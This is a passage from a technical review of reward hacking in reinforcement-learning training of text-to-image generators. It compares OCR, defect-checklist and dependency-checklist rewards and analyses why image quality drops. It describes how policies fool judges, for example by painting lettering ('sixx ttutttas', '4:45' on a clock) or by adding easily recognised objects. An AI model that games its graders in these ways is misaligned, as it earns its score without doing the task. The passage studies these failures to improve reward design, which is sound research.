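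Training FLUX.1-dev with the full reward raised its share of well-formed characters from 97.6% to 98.8%, halving the share of malformed ones, and raised its score for matching the requested text from 0.60 to 0.72. For Chinese text from Qwen-Image, a generator that already renders text well, the share of well-formed characters was 95.3% with the OCR reward and 97.3% with TextPecker. TextPecker itself produced all of these scores, so they may include errors that the policy learned to exploit. The benchmarks' original text scores, which rely on other readers, support part of the gain for FLUX.1-dev. The version trained with TextPecker beat the one trained with the OCR reward by 0.845 to 0.754 on one benchmark and by 0.811 to 0.736 on another, and the two were level on a third.

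The two measures sometimes disagree. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one benchmark, training with TextPecker instead of the OCR reward raised the original word accuracy by 0.083 but lowered TextPecker's own text score by 0.078. Zhu and colleagues think this shows that OCR-based measures overrate malformed text. It could equally reflect mistakes by their detector, and only people reading the images could determine which explanation is right.

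A better text-reading model also doesn't improve the rest of the image. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on text rewards alone makes images look worse, and in further experiments they added PickScore and a separate aesthetic score to the reward.

### Checking for specific defects

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TextAlign*, replaced the single text score with eight yes/no questions about defects, which a vision-language judge, Qwen3.5-9B, answers in three separate calls:

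- At the global level, the judge reports whether readable text is missing altogether and whether any characters are badly misshapen.
- At the word level, it reports whether words are missing, added or replaced.
- At the glyph level, meaning individual characters, it reports whether characters are missing, added or replaced.

The reward is the share of questions for which the judge finds no defect. "OPEM" has one replaced character, so it should get 7/8, or about 0.88.

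This separates kinds of error that a single edit distance mixes together, but it ignores how many errors of each kind there are, so one replaced letter lowers the score as much as ten. The equal weights also let an image without any text outscore a flawed attempt. The image without text has two or three defects, depending on whether the judge counts missing characters as well as missing words, and so gets 0.75 or 0.63. An image that attempts a long slogan but has a misshapen letter, a missing word, a replaced word and an added character gets 0.50. In a rollout group with both, the update would reinforce the image without text.

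Cui and colleagues' results don't suggest that this happened. They tested the trained models with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, an OCR model that wasn't used in the reward. The F1 score for matching the requested words rose from 0.53 to 0.58 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.87 to 0.89 for Z-Image-Turbo, a faster and stronger generator. The share of images with exactly the right words rose from 0.53 to 0.56 for Z-Image-Turbo. Scores for overall image quality barely changed. In a user study, participants voted for the trained models more often than for the originals, both for accurate text and for how well it fitted into the scene.

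The gains are modest, and it's unclear how much of them comes from using three levels of questions. Removing the character-level questions eliminated the improvement in edit distance for FLUX.1-dev. But for Z-Image-Turbo, removing the word-level questions gave a better edit-distance score than the full reward, 0.900 against 0.889. The main results also don't include a model trained with an ordinary OCR reward, so they don't show that eight questions work better than a single edit-distance measure.

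They also don't show that the letters became better formed, because an OCR model did the measuring. A general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers the reward's only question about letter shape. Qwen3-VL-8B, an earlier model in the same family, missed nearly all malformed characters in Zhu and colleagues' test. If Qwen3.5-9B has the same weakness, that question will seldom affect the reward.

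### Breaking Chinese characters into parts

Xie and colleagues address the lack of partial credit for nearly correct characters, which is a more serious problem in Chinese than in English. A Chinese character often combines several smaller components, and a generator may draw most of them correctly but spoil one. An ordinary OCR reward gives no credit if the OCR model reads the result as a different character, and TextPecker gives none for a character it marks as malformed. Repairing one component may therefore leave the reward unchanged, even though the character has improved.

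Their method, IDSpect, describes each character as a sequence of components and spatial relations. The character 明 ("bright"), for example, consists of a left-right relation, 日 ("sun") and 月 ("moon"). A specially trained reader predicts this sequence from the image, and the program compares it with the sequence for the requested text:

r = 2C / (N_target + N_read)

Here C is the number of matching items, N_target is the number of items in the requested text, and N_read is the number the reader returns. If the policy draws 日 in the right place but turns 月 into something else, two of the three items match and the reward is 4/6, or 0.67.

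Each requested item can earn credit only once. If the image contains three copies of 明, the score falls to 6/12, or 0.5. The full IDSpect reward averages this score with the OCR score that ignores extra text, so the three copies get 0.75 overall instead of full marks.

To discourage the text-recognition model from guessing, Xie and colleagues rendered a million training images of text in which rare and common characters appear about equally often and in random order. The neighbouring characters then give no clue about a damaged one, so the model has to rely on the damaged character's shape.

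Xie and colleagues trained Qwen-Image on IDSpect's combined reward and graded it with TextPecker. The share of well-formed characters reached 97.9%, compared with 97.3% for the version trained on TextPecker's reward and 95.3% for the version trained on an OCR reward. The score for matching the requested text was 0.911, compared with 0.897 and 0.874. IDSpect therefore did better on TextPecker's measure than a model trained to maximise it. But they took the figures for the other versions from published results instead of repeating the training, and differences in the training set-up could account for a gap as small as 0.6 percentage points.

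In another version, the program compared the components with the text an OCR model had read from the image, not with the requested text, so a policy could satisfy the comparison by drawing the wrong character neatly. The characters were just as well formed, at 98.0%, but the text score fell to 0.901.

IDSpect's reader still recognizes only a fixed list of components. Its training images show valid characters from ordinary fonts, so it may match a component with a missing or extra stroke to the nearest one on the list, the same silent correction on a smaller scale. The method also requires a writing system whose characters divide into standard parts, so it can't be used to catch the extra bar on the E in "OPEN".

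## How are question-answering and vision-language judges fooled?

A vision-language judge can check more of a prompt than a detector or an OCR model, but the reward depends only on the words the judge returns or the probability it assigns to one of them. An image scores well if anything in it leads to the right answer, including a word painted on a wall or an object the prompt didn't request. How easily this happens depends on the questions the developer asks and how the answers become a score.

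### From captions to yes/no questions

To get the descriptions for their reward, Black and colleagues asked LLaVA only the open question "what is happening in this image?" They compared each answer with the prompt using BERTScore, which relies on a language model to turn each word into a vector, so that words with similar meanings get similar vectors. In the recall version that they used, the program finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities:

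r = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(pᵢ, dⱼ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the vectors for the prompt's words, and the d's are the vectors for the description's words. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

For the prompt "a red ball on a blue table", the description "a red ball and a piano on a blue table" scores almost as high as a perfect match, because the score depends only on whether the description covers the prompt's words. A correct image can also lose reward if LLaVA's short description leaves out the colour of the table. Black and colleagues note that a detail affects the reward only to the extent that LLaVA can detect it.

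Asking about each detail separately makes omissions less likely. In TIFA, a benchmark from 2023, a language model writes questions from the prompt, a visual question-answering model answers them, and the score is the share of correct answers. For the ball and the table, there might be five questions:

- Is there a ball?
- Is there a table?
- Is the ball red?
- Is the table blue?
- Is the ball on the table?

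Unlike the open question, each of these tells the model what to look for, which also hints at the expected answer.

VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and takes the model's probability for "yes" as the score. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, used a similar reward that compares "yes" only with "no":

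r = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no))

where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the raw scores that the model gives the two words before it picks one.

Using the probability of "yes" as the reward can separate two images that would both get the answer "no", which helps on hard prompts. But the advantage formula rescales rewards within each rollout group, so an image with a "yes" probability of 0.018 among others at 0.002 is reinforced as strongly as a single correct image would be. The judge's answer is "no" for every image in the group, and the small increase could come from a brighter red or a stray word.

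Some researchers instead fine-tune a general model to judge whether an image matches its prompt. One such judge is the outcome reward model (ORM). When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on the ORM's score for about 3,000 steps, the score rose steadily. VQAScore, which is meant to measure the same property, showed no consistent rise, so part of the gain may be specific to the ORM. Still, Janus-Pro's score for consistency with the prompt on WISE, a separate benchmark, rose from 0.24 to 0.32. Training on the detector reward alone raised it only to 0.29, and training on the human-preference reward alone raised it to 0.30.

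The ORM often gives different images exactly the same score. In the 202 pairs of clean and defective images that Hong and colleagues assembled, it gave both images the same score in 149, scored the clean image higher in 39, and scored the defective one higher in 14. Since the score is a probability, this many exact ties suggest that it is usually very close to 0 or 1.

The ORM's scores can also completely contradict a detector's. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gave both images full marks and the ORM gave both 0. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the ORM gave the clean image 0.60 and the defective one 1.0.

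### Questions that depend on other questions

A plain checklist can give credit for the properties of an object that isn't there. Suppose the image shows a red apple on a blue table but not the ball the prompt asked for. The judge should answer "no" to "Is the ball red?", but it may answer "yes" because of the apple. The image also gets a point for including the table and another for making it blue, so it scores three out of five without the main object.

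The Davidsonian Scene Graph, another evaluation method from 2023, arranges questions by dependency to prevent this. "Is the ball red?" and "Is the ball on the table?" both depend on "Is there a ball?", so a "no" to that question cancels the other two. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of checklist into a training reward.

Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions for each prompt in advance and records which ones depend on others. During training, a vision-language judge, Qwen3.5-27B, answers them. A program then goes through the answers, starting with the questions that have no prerequisites. When a question fails, the program sets every question that depends on it to 0. The reward is the share of questions that still have a "yes", and "irrelevant" counts as 0.

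The table shows how the two methods score different images for the prompt "a red ball on a blue table", depending on the judge's mistakes.

| Image | Judge's mistake | Plain checklist | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball on a blue table | None | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| White ball on a blue table | None | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Empty blue table | None | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Red apple on a blue table | Counts the apple's colour as the ball's | 3/5 | 2/5 |
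| Red apple on a blue table | Takes the apple for a ball | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Red ball on a blue table | Answers "no" to "Is there a ball?" | 4/5 | 2/5 |

Suppose half the images in a rollout group show an empty blue table and the other half show a blue table with an apple, and the judge mistakes the apple's colour for the ball's. The plain checklist gives the apple images an advantage of +1 and the empty tables −1, so the policy learns to add red objects that aren't balls. With dependencies, every image scores 2/5, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

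In the *Arena-T2I Hard* experiments, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and the checklist together, with and without the dependencies. Gemini 3 Flash then compared images from the two versions on 1,000 prompts. The version without dependencies won 45.8% of the comparisons, a modest loss but the largest from any change they made to the checklist. Because the comparison covered image quality as well as faithfulness, it doesn't measure how many false passes the dependencies prevented.

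Dependencies also amplify some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge overlooks a ball, a perfect image's score drops to 2/5 instead of 4/5. If it mistakes an apple for a ball, the image's score rises from 2/5 to 5/5.

A single question can carry similar weight in real training prompts. The median prompt in Ban and colleagues' training set has 17 questions, and a median of five depend directly on the most important one. A wrong answer to that question can therefore change about a third of the reward. The scoring rule implies that a policy can gain the most reward by generating objects that the judge mistakes for the requested ones, although the experiment didn't test this.

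### Writing the answer into the picture

A judge that can read may base its answer on lettering in the image instead of the objects, which researchers call a typographic attack. The clearest example from training is still a picture of eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas", generated in 2023 by Black and colleagues' policy based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the lettering leads LLaVA to describe six turtles, its description matches the prompt regardless of how many turtles there are. The words can be misspelled as long as LLaVA recognises the number.

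Black and colleagues present the picture as an example in an appendix on overoptimisation. They don't report what share of the images contained lettering, or whether erasing it lowers the reward. The example shows that a policy can learn this trick through reinforcement learning, but not how often that happens.

Sabour and colleagues ran into the same trick with a newer judge in 2025, although they weren't training a generator to raise the judge's score. They used a search that steers each image while the generator is still making it. Their generator was a version of FLUX.1-dev turned into a flow map, a network that can jump from a partly noisy image to an estimate of the finished one. The search works in four steps:

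1. It starts with several candidate images made of random noise.
2. At each noise-removal step, it uses the flow map to estimate how each candidate will look when finished, and the judge scores the estimate.
3. It adjusts each candidate in the direction that raises the judge's probability of "yes".
4. At intervals, it keeps the highest-scoring candidates, copies them and continues.

The generator's weights don't change during the search, so it doesn't learn the trick and the next search starts from scratch.

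For the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", the judge's question was "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced an image with "4:45" written on the clock face instead of a clock set to that time, and the image got a high reward.

The search has more information than a policy in training because it uses the gradient of the reward, which indicates how changes to the image would affect the judge's answer. Flow-GRPO only receives a score for each finished image, so a policy must produce some lettering by chance before training can reinforce it. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that methods with access to the gradient are more prone to reward hacking. The clock is therefore good evidence that a judge from 2025 can accept a written time in place of the correct hands, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning would have led to the same result.

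Sabour and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was a longer question that rules out known tricks. Similarly, in a separate benchmark test, they asked the judge whether the prompt was a correct caption and told it to answer "no" if the image was blurry or pixelated. Longer questions worked when there were only a few loopholes, but became brittle with four or more conditions. They say the reward then became opaque and the search got stuck in local maxima, which are images that no small change would improve even though much better ones exist.

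The formula for the "yes" probability suggests a reason. If a question has four conditions, failing any one of them can be enough for a confident "no". Suppose an image fails all four, and fixing one raises ℓ_yes − ℓ_no from −6 to −4. The reward rises only from 0.002 to 0.018, so the search gets little signal that the change improved the image. Because the reward is a single number, it also doesn't show which conditions still fail.

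The other remedy was to divide the question into simpler ones and add up their rewards. For the clock, the simpler questions were whether the hour hand lay between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was on the 9, and whether the second hand was on the 12.

Writing "4:45" on the face doesn't directly satisfy any of these questions, and each correctly placed hand can raise the total by almost a full point. The judge must run once per question, but Sabour and colleagues found this approach more robust and used it to produce clocks with the correct time. They don't give success rates for either remedy. A judge might still read "4:45" and infer where the hands should be without checking them, so the simpler questions may not fully prevent the exploit.

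Unrequested lettering has also appeared in more recent training, but probably for a different reason. Ban and colleagues, who combined preference and checklist rewards, examined 205 failures from an early version of their trained FLUX.2-dev. Garbled or unrequested text was one of two recurring problems. In one example, the model put meaningless strings on a napkin although the prompt didn't call for any text. They treat this as an exploit of the preference reward. Unlike the turtle lettering, the strings don't appear to have given the checklist judge an answer.

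### Adding objects that are easy to recognise

Most checklist questions test whether something is present. An extra object can help the judge recognise the requested content, and it does not lower the score unless another question covers unwanted objects.

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward and a dependency checklist, following the method from *Arena-T2I Hard*. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea, but the trained model also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues call this over-satisfying the prompt, and suggest that the checklist may encourage extra objects because they make the requested concepts easier to recognise.

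Suppose a checklist contains the questions "Are there children's toys?" and "Are the toys made of steam?", with the second depending on the first. If the judge recognises a faint horse in the steam 60% of the time, the expected score for the first question is 0.6. A solid wooden horse raises that score to nearly 1 and keeps the second question from being cancelled by a "no" to the first. The judge can then answer "yes" to both, using the wooden horse for the first and the steam for the second, because neither question tests the word "only" in the prompt.

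The prompt rules out solid toys, so if the checklist accepts the image with the toy horse, that is a false pass. If the prompt didn't rule them out, the same behaviour would clutter the image, making it worse in a way that isn't measured.

But the checklist may not be the cause. Training on a preference reward alone also made the model add generic decoration, and the policy that added the horse had trained on both rewards. Ban and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility and support it with a single image. Adding questions about unwanted content removed some of the extra objects, but they would probably have done so whichever reward had encouraged those objects.

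A policy can also make the requested objects easier to recognise by changing the style of the image. Black and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts about 45 kinds of animal riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic during training, although the reward didn't specify a style.

They suggest two possible reasons. LLaVA may recognise simple, cartoon-like images more easily, in which case the policy was exploiting a bias in the judge. Or the generator's original training data may have shown animals doing such things mostly in illustrations, so it picked up the style as it learned to draw the activity. They didn't test which was right. One way would be to give LLaVA photographs and cartoons that show the same scenes equally well and compare the rewards.

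Hong and colleagues found a related change in Janus-Pro, a newer model, which produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects after training on the ORM. They attribute this to the fact that the reward mainly measures whether the objects match the prompt. The ORM and LLaVA work quite differently, so this result makes it more plausible that judges in general give higher scores to images that are easy to read. But they didn't test whether the ORM scores a simple scene higher than a busy one with the same content.

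### Vague and leading questions

Poorly worded questions could also let wrong images pass, although the evidence is mostly indirect. A language model wrote about 182,000 questions for the 10,000 training prompts that Ban and colleagues used. They acknowledge that no humans checked the questions, so some may be wrong or ambiguous.

A vague question doesn't specify how much of the prompt the image must match. If the prompt asks for a red ball on a blue table, "Does the image match the prompt overall?" could get a "yes" for a red ball on a green table if the judge gives more weight to the ball. The *Arena-T2I Hard* experiments come closest to testing this. Ban and colleagues replaced each prompt's checklist with 15 fixed, general questions, such as whether the image was faithful overall and whether the key objects were present. The resulting model scored 3.4 percentage points below an even result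 against the one trained on specific questions, in comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash. They think the general questions missed how the parts of each prompt fit together. The result suggests that vague questions make a weaker reward, but it doesn't show that the policy exploited them.

Other questions assume something that the prompt doesn't mention. Sabour and colleagues' third clock question is about where the second hand is pointing, but the prompt doesn't require a second hand. If a clock has only two hands, the judge could reasonably answer "no" or treat the question as irrelevant. Either answer would score 0 under the *Arena-T2I Hard* rules. A policy trained on this question could therefore increase its reward by adding a second hand to a clock that was already correct.

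Yes/no questions can also lead the judge, because the checklist asks about requested content and "yes" earns the reward. A judge that says "yes" too readily scores images too high. In group-based training, this does little harm if it raises every image's score by the same amount, because the advantage formula subtracts the group's mean. But when some images are more likely than others to draw a mistaken "yes", training reinforces false passes. For example, the apple makes the judge more likely to say that the missing ball is red.

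Answers also depend on how a developer asks the questions. Ban and colleagues compared sending all the questions about an image in one call with sending them one at a time. The two methods gave the same answer to 93.8% of questions on average. With about 18 questions per prompt, that means roughly one answer per image changed. If these changes are random, a policy can't learn to exploit them, but they add noise. When the images in a group are about equally good, a single changed answer can decide which ones the update reinforces.

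The model that writes the questions also affects the scores. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the checklists for the benchmark's 310 prompts, the scores of all 11 image generators fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved by more than one place in the ranking. That stability is reassuring for a benchmark, which averages over many prompts. But training compares images made for a single prompt, where one badly worded question can have a much larger effect.

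Ambiguous questions are also hard to separate from mistakes by the judge. One person answered all 1,810 questions in Ban and colleagues' test, and Qwen3.5-27B agreed with 91.9% of the answers. The remaining 8.1% may include questions that a second person would have answered differently.

Finally, a judge may answer from what is usual instead of what the image shows. Most bicycles have round wheels and most cups have their handles on the outside, so a judge could miss it when an image gets an unusual detail wrong. Some of Sabour and colleagues' examples suggest that this isn't always a problem. Their search produced a bicycle with square wheels and a coffee cup with its handle on the inside, although the original generator had failed on both prompts. The judge's score guided the search, so the judge could probably tell the unusual versions from the ordinary ones. But these are selected examples,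 so they don't show how often a judge misses such details.

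## Why does image quality fall while the checks keep passing?

Image quality can fall even when the checks make no mistakes. The detector and the OCR reader correctly pass a picture with exactly four giraffes and a correctly spelled sign, even if the giraffes have smeared coats and stand on a blank lawn.

### The same score with and without the damage

The clearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' training runs with and without a KL penalty, which covered both the GenEval and OCR rewards. They scored the DrawBench images with DeQA and four other measures. The Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive an image is, while ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward also take the prompt into account, so they reflect faithfulness as well as looks.

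| Training | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval reward, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval reward, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| OCR reward, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
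| OCR reward, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |

Without the penalty, all five measures fell under both rewards. The GenEval reward did more harm, lowering DeQA by 1.30 points compared with 0.41 for the OCR reward. As a rough estimate from the Bradley–Terry formula, a PickScore gap of 1.18 points (22.34 versus 21.16) means people would prefer the original model's image about 76% of the time.

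Image quality also fell on prompts that the detector had never scored. The same network generates images for both GenEval's templates and DrawBench's more varied prompts, so an update that helps it place benches can worsen images for unrelated prompts.

One policy reached 0.95 on GenEval with a DeQA score of 4.01, so a model can score that high without losing image quality. Many versions of the network seem to reach 0.95, including some that produce poor images. The detector reward doesn't distinguish these from the ones that produce good images, and training without a penalty ended at a poor one.

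The penalty makes training longer, so a developer with a fixed budget may still have to choose between a higher score and better images. An average can also hide occasional reward hacking that remained despite the penalty. If one image in 20 were as bad as the average image from the unpenalized policy, and the rest were as good as the original model's, the average DeQA score would be 4.07 − 0.05 × 1.30, or about 4.01, which matches the measured score. A tiny loss in every image would produce the same average, and the published figures don't show which happened.

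The result for text is also less certain, because a KL penalty didn't solve the problem in Mao and colleagues' OCR run. A developer may have to search for a setting that preserves image quality while the generator learns to render text correctly.

### How a pass mark favours plain images

Image quality falls partly because the pressure against overlapping animals can also discourage richer scenes. Suppose a policy makes eight images for "a photo of four giraffes". (Liu and colleagues use groups of 24, but eight simplifies the arithmetic.) Four images show the animals on bare ground in even light, and four show them at dusk in tall grass that hides parts of their legs. All eight are correct, but the detector passes all the plain images and misses an animal in two of the richer ones.

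| Images | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, passed | 4 | 1 | +0.577 |
| Rich, passed | 2 | 1 | +0.577 |
| Rich, failed | 2 | 0 | −1.732 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The plain images have an average advantage of +0.577, while the rich images, with two passes and two failures, average −0.577. The update therefore pushes the policy away from dusk and tall grass, although the prompt allows both and the rich images are just as faithful.

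The pressure against rich images doesn't ease as they become rare. If only one of the eight is rich, it passes half the time, in which case all eight images score the same and the group doesn't change the policy. The other half of the time it fails and gets an advantage of −2.65. Its average advantage is therefore −1.32, more than twice as far below zero as before. The pressure ends only when the policy stops drawing such scenes or the detector stops failing them.

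Even a perfect detector would give a sharp photograph and a smeared one the same score if both showed the requested four giraffes. The two images would then get the same advantage, so training would not favor the sharp one.

A vision-language judge would create the same pressure if it answered "yes" more reliably for simple scenes. There is no direct test of this, but there is a related case involving CLIP, the caption-matching network. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP underrates images with a lot of detail beyond the prompt. They approximate its score as

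score ≈ I_shared / √(I_text · I_image)

where I_text is the amount of information in the prompt, I_image is the amount in the image, and I_shared is the part that the two have in common. If a prompt contains 4 units of information and a plain image conveys all of them and adds 4 more, the score is 4/√(4 · 8), or 0.71. A richer image that conveys the same 4 units and adds 12 scores 4/√(4 · 16), or 0.50. Nothing requested is missing from the richer image, but its extra detail lowers the score.

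The formula is a way of thinking about CLIP and isn't derived from how CLIP works, so the evidence matters more. Ba and colleagues took images that people had preferred in an existing dataset and paired them with new ones that a stronger generator made from expanded versions of the prompts. CLIP scored the new, richer image higher in 53% of the pairs, barely better than guessing, while PickScore did so in 75%. The test assumes that the richer image is better. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to raise its CLIP score, the Aesthetic Score fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and a measure of visual detail based on JPEG compression fell from 313 to 280.

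This is only weak evidence that a text-matching reward can strip out detail. Ba and colleagues mark the run as a crash, and their training method used the gradient of the score, which Flow-GRPO doesn't. The JPEG measure is also a poor guide to quality on its own. FLUX.1-dev scored only 271 on it but had a higher Aesthetic Score (6.44) than the original Turbo model.

### Why texture can break down

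A preference for plain scenes doesn't fully explain why the DeQA score fell to 2.77 in Liu and colleagues' results. DeQA measures distortion and damaged texture, and a picture of giraffes on bare ground can be free of both.

Random drift probably contributes to the decline in image quality. If passing has nothing to do with texture, the reward shouldn't push texture in any direction on average. But a rollout group contains only 24 images, so by chance the images that pass will have slightly different textures from the ones that fail. The update reinforces those differences along with the correct counts, and the resulting changes in texture can add up over many updates. The original model learned its textures from a very large number of real pictures, so most random changes to them are likely to make the images look less real.

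The mathematics of Flow-GRPO suggests that this drift should be strongest in fine detail. In Liu and colleagues' method, the KL penalty for one noise-removal step is

D_KL = (Δt / 2) · (σ(1 − t) / 2t + 1/σ)² · ‖v − v_ref‖²

where v and v_ref are the predictions of the trained and original networks, Δt is the length of the step and σ sets the amount of added noise. They use σ = 0.7 · √(t / (1 − t)), which simplifies the formula to

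D_KL ≈ 1.58 · Δt · ((1 − t) / t) · ‖v − v_ref‖²

The time t runs from 1 for pure noise down to 0 for the finished image. The factor (1 − t)/t rises from 0.11 at t = 0.9, near the start of generation, to 9 at t = 0.1, near the end. For steps of equal length, the penalty for the same change in the prediction is therefore 81 times as large near the end.

The reward's own push on the prediction grows with the square root of that factor, so it is nine times as strong at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. The early steps settle the overall layout, such as how many giraffes there are and where they stand, and the late steps settle texture and fine detail. Without a penalty, the reward pushes hardest on the steps that determine texture, even though it contains almost no information about texture. With a penalty, changes at those steps are also penalized the most.

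This explanation is an inference from the formulas, but it fits Wang and colleagues' results with the OCR reward. Their correction preserved image quality, and part of it was evening out the updates across the steps.

The detector also scores 10-step images during training, and these contain little fine detail. Liu and colleagues' examples show drifting colours and blurred details at this setting. The detector can still count giraffes in blurred images, and they found that this shortcut sped up training without lowering the final reward. But it makes the reward depend even less on the details of the images that users will eventually see. The shortcut can't be the whole cause, though, because the penalized policies also trained on 10-step images and kept their quality.

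### Changing the update but not the check

If the rule that turns scores into training updates is partly to blame, a different rule should reduce the loss of image quality even with the same detector. Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, tested such a rule on the same generator and tasks.

Flow-GRPO gives every noise-removal step the same credit, based on the finished image. Shao and colleagues instead have the network directly estimate the finished image after each step, and the reward program scores that estimate. A step's value, Q, is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, with later scores counting for less. Steps with higher values get more weight in the update.

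They also changed the advantage formula. Apart from the weight for each step, their version works out as

A = (Q − mean(Q)) / std(Q) + k · Q

where k is a constant that they set for each task. The first part is the ordinary advantage. It causes trouble when all the images in a group score nearly the same, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a trivial gap into a strong push. Shao and colleagues show a group with a standard deviation of 0.0008. A difference of 0.001 between two images, which could easily be noise in the reward, becomes a difference of 1.25 in their advantages. The added part, k · Q, depends on how high the score is and not only on how it compares with the rest of the group.

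Without a KL penalty, this method scored 0.97 on GenEval and 3.45 on DeQA, compared with 0.95 and 2.77 for Flow-GRPO. Its ImageReward score was 0.94, compared with 0.44. On the OCR task, its accuracy was 0.95 and its DeQA score was 3.98, compared with 0.93 and 3.66. The method therefore avoided about half of Flow-GRPO's drop in DeQA under the GenEval reward and more than three quarters under the OCR reward.

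The detector and the OCR reader were the same as before, so a large part of the quality loss doesn't come from what they accept, and "reward hacking" is a slightly misleading name for it. Some of the damage is a side effect of noisy training that the reward doesn't correct, like the broken bicycles Ma and colleagues observed in Janus-Pro.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because most of the Flow-GRPO figures are identical to those Liu and colleagues published, and small differences in set-up could account for some of the gap. The new method also didn't remove the loss in image quality, since its DeQA score of 3.45 is still well below the original 4.07. Adding a KL penalty raised the score to 4.05. On the OCR task, scoring the developing image and changing the advantage formula each helped when tested separately, with DeQA scores of 3.86 and 3.88.

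### Faithfulness against appeal

The runs described so far used detectors and OCR readers. A checklist should cover more of the picture, especially in the *Arena-T2I Hard* experiments by Ban and colleagues, where the prompts come from real users and often specify a style or mood.

Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on one reward at a time. On 1,000 separate prompts, they tracked the score from their faithfulness checklist and two human-preference scores, PickScore and the newer HPSv3. Training on the checklist alone raised the faithfulness score by 8% but didn't raise either preference score. Training on HPSv3 alone raised HPSv3 by 33% and lowered faithfulness by about 14%.

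When part of the experiment was repeated on FLUX.1-dev for 1,250 steps, training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%.

A 2.5% fall in PickScore matters because PickScore values lie close together. If the original FLUX.1-dev scores about 22, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does on DrawBench, the fall is about 0.55 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would then prefer the original model's image about 63% of the time. Because PickScore also partly rewards faithfulness, which had improved, the images may have lost more visual appeal than the score indicates.

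Proportionally, this fall matches the one in PickScore that Liu and colleagues measured after OCR training without a penalty, and is about half the fall after GenEval training. The checklist's wider coverage may explain why it did less harm than the detector, but the runs differ in too many other ways to be sure.

One of those differences is the KL penalty. Ban and colleagues used a small one for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and none for FLUX.1-dev, where PickScore fell. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding but doesn't test it, because the generators were different too.

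The experiments also suggest that faithfulness can improve without reducing appeal. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on the checklist and PickScore together, faithfulness rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Faithfulness rose less when they trained on the checklist alone for the same number of steps. But both scores were rewards in the combined run, so some of the gains may come from exploiting them.

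### When the measures disagree

Hong and colleagues tracked more quality measures than anyone else in this group, and their results are the hardest to interpret. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with rewards from either the Grounding DINO detector or the ORM, the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose steadily while HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA clearly fell.

The trained models also drew duplicated limbs and merged bodies. Neither reward does much to discourage these defects, since each gave the clean image and the defective one the same score in more than 70% of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs.

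So far this looks like another case of quality falling while the check keeps passing. Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on three benchmarks that use vision-language models to rate images. WISE uses prompts that require some general knowledge, and GPT-4o scores the images for realism and aesthetic quality. LMM4LMM's "perception" score covers clarity, authenticity and looks. EvalAlign's "faithfulness" score includes how well an image's content matches reality.

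| Measure | 1B original | 1B, detector | 1B, ORM | 7B original | 7B, detector | 7B, ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE realism | 0.355 | 0.410 | 0.475 | 0.547 | 0.517 | 0.580 |
| WISE aesthetic quality | 0.379 | 0.440 | 0.506 | 0.553 | 0.544 | 0.598 |
| LMM4LMM perception | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.450 |
| EvalAlign faithfulness | 0.764 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.861 |

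For the smaller model, realism and aesthetic quality rose under both rewards, although the Aesthetic Score had fallen during training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, realism rose under the ORM but fell under the detector reward. The trained model did better than its original in 12 of the 16 comparisons. From this table alone, a reader would conclude that training on faithfulness usually makes images better.

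Model size may explain part of the pattern. The small Janus-Pro often fails to draw a recognizable object, so a reward for recognizable objects can also make its images more realistic. The 7-billion-parameter model starts from a much higher level, so it has less to gain from this reward and its gains offset less of the loss in quality. This would also explain the large decline that Liu and colleagues saw, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already drew good images before training. None of these experiments tests the explanation, however, and the 7-billion-parameter model's realism fell by only 0.03.

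The other part of the explanation is that the measures respond to different things. Hong and colleagues used their image pairs to test the quality scores as well as the rewards:

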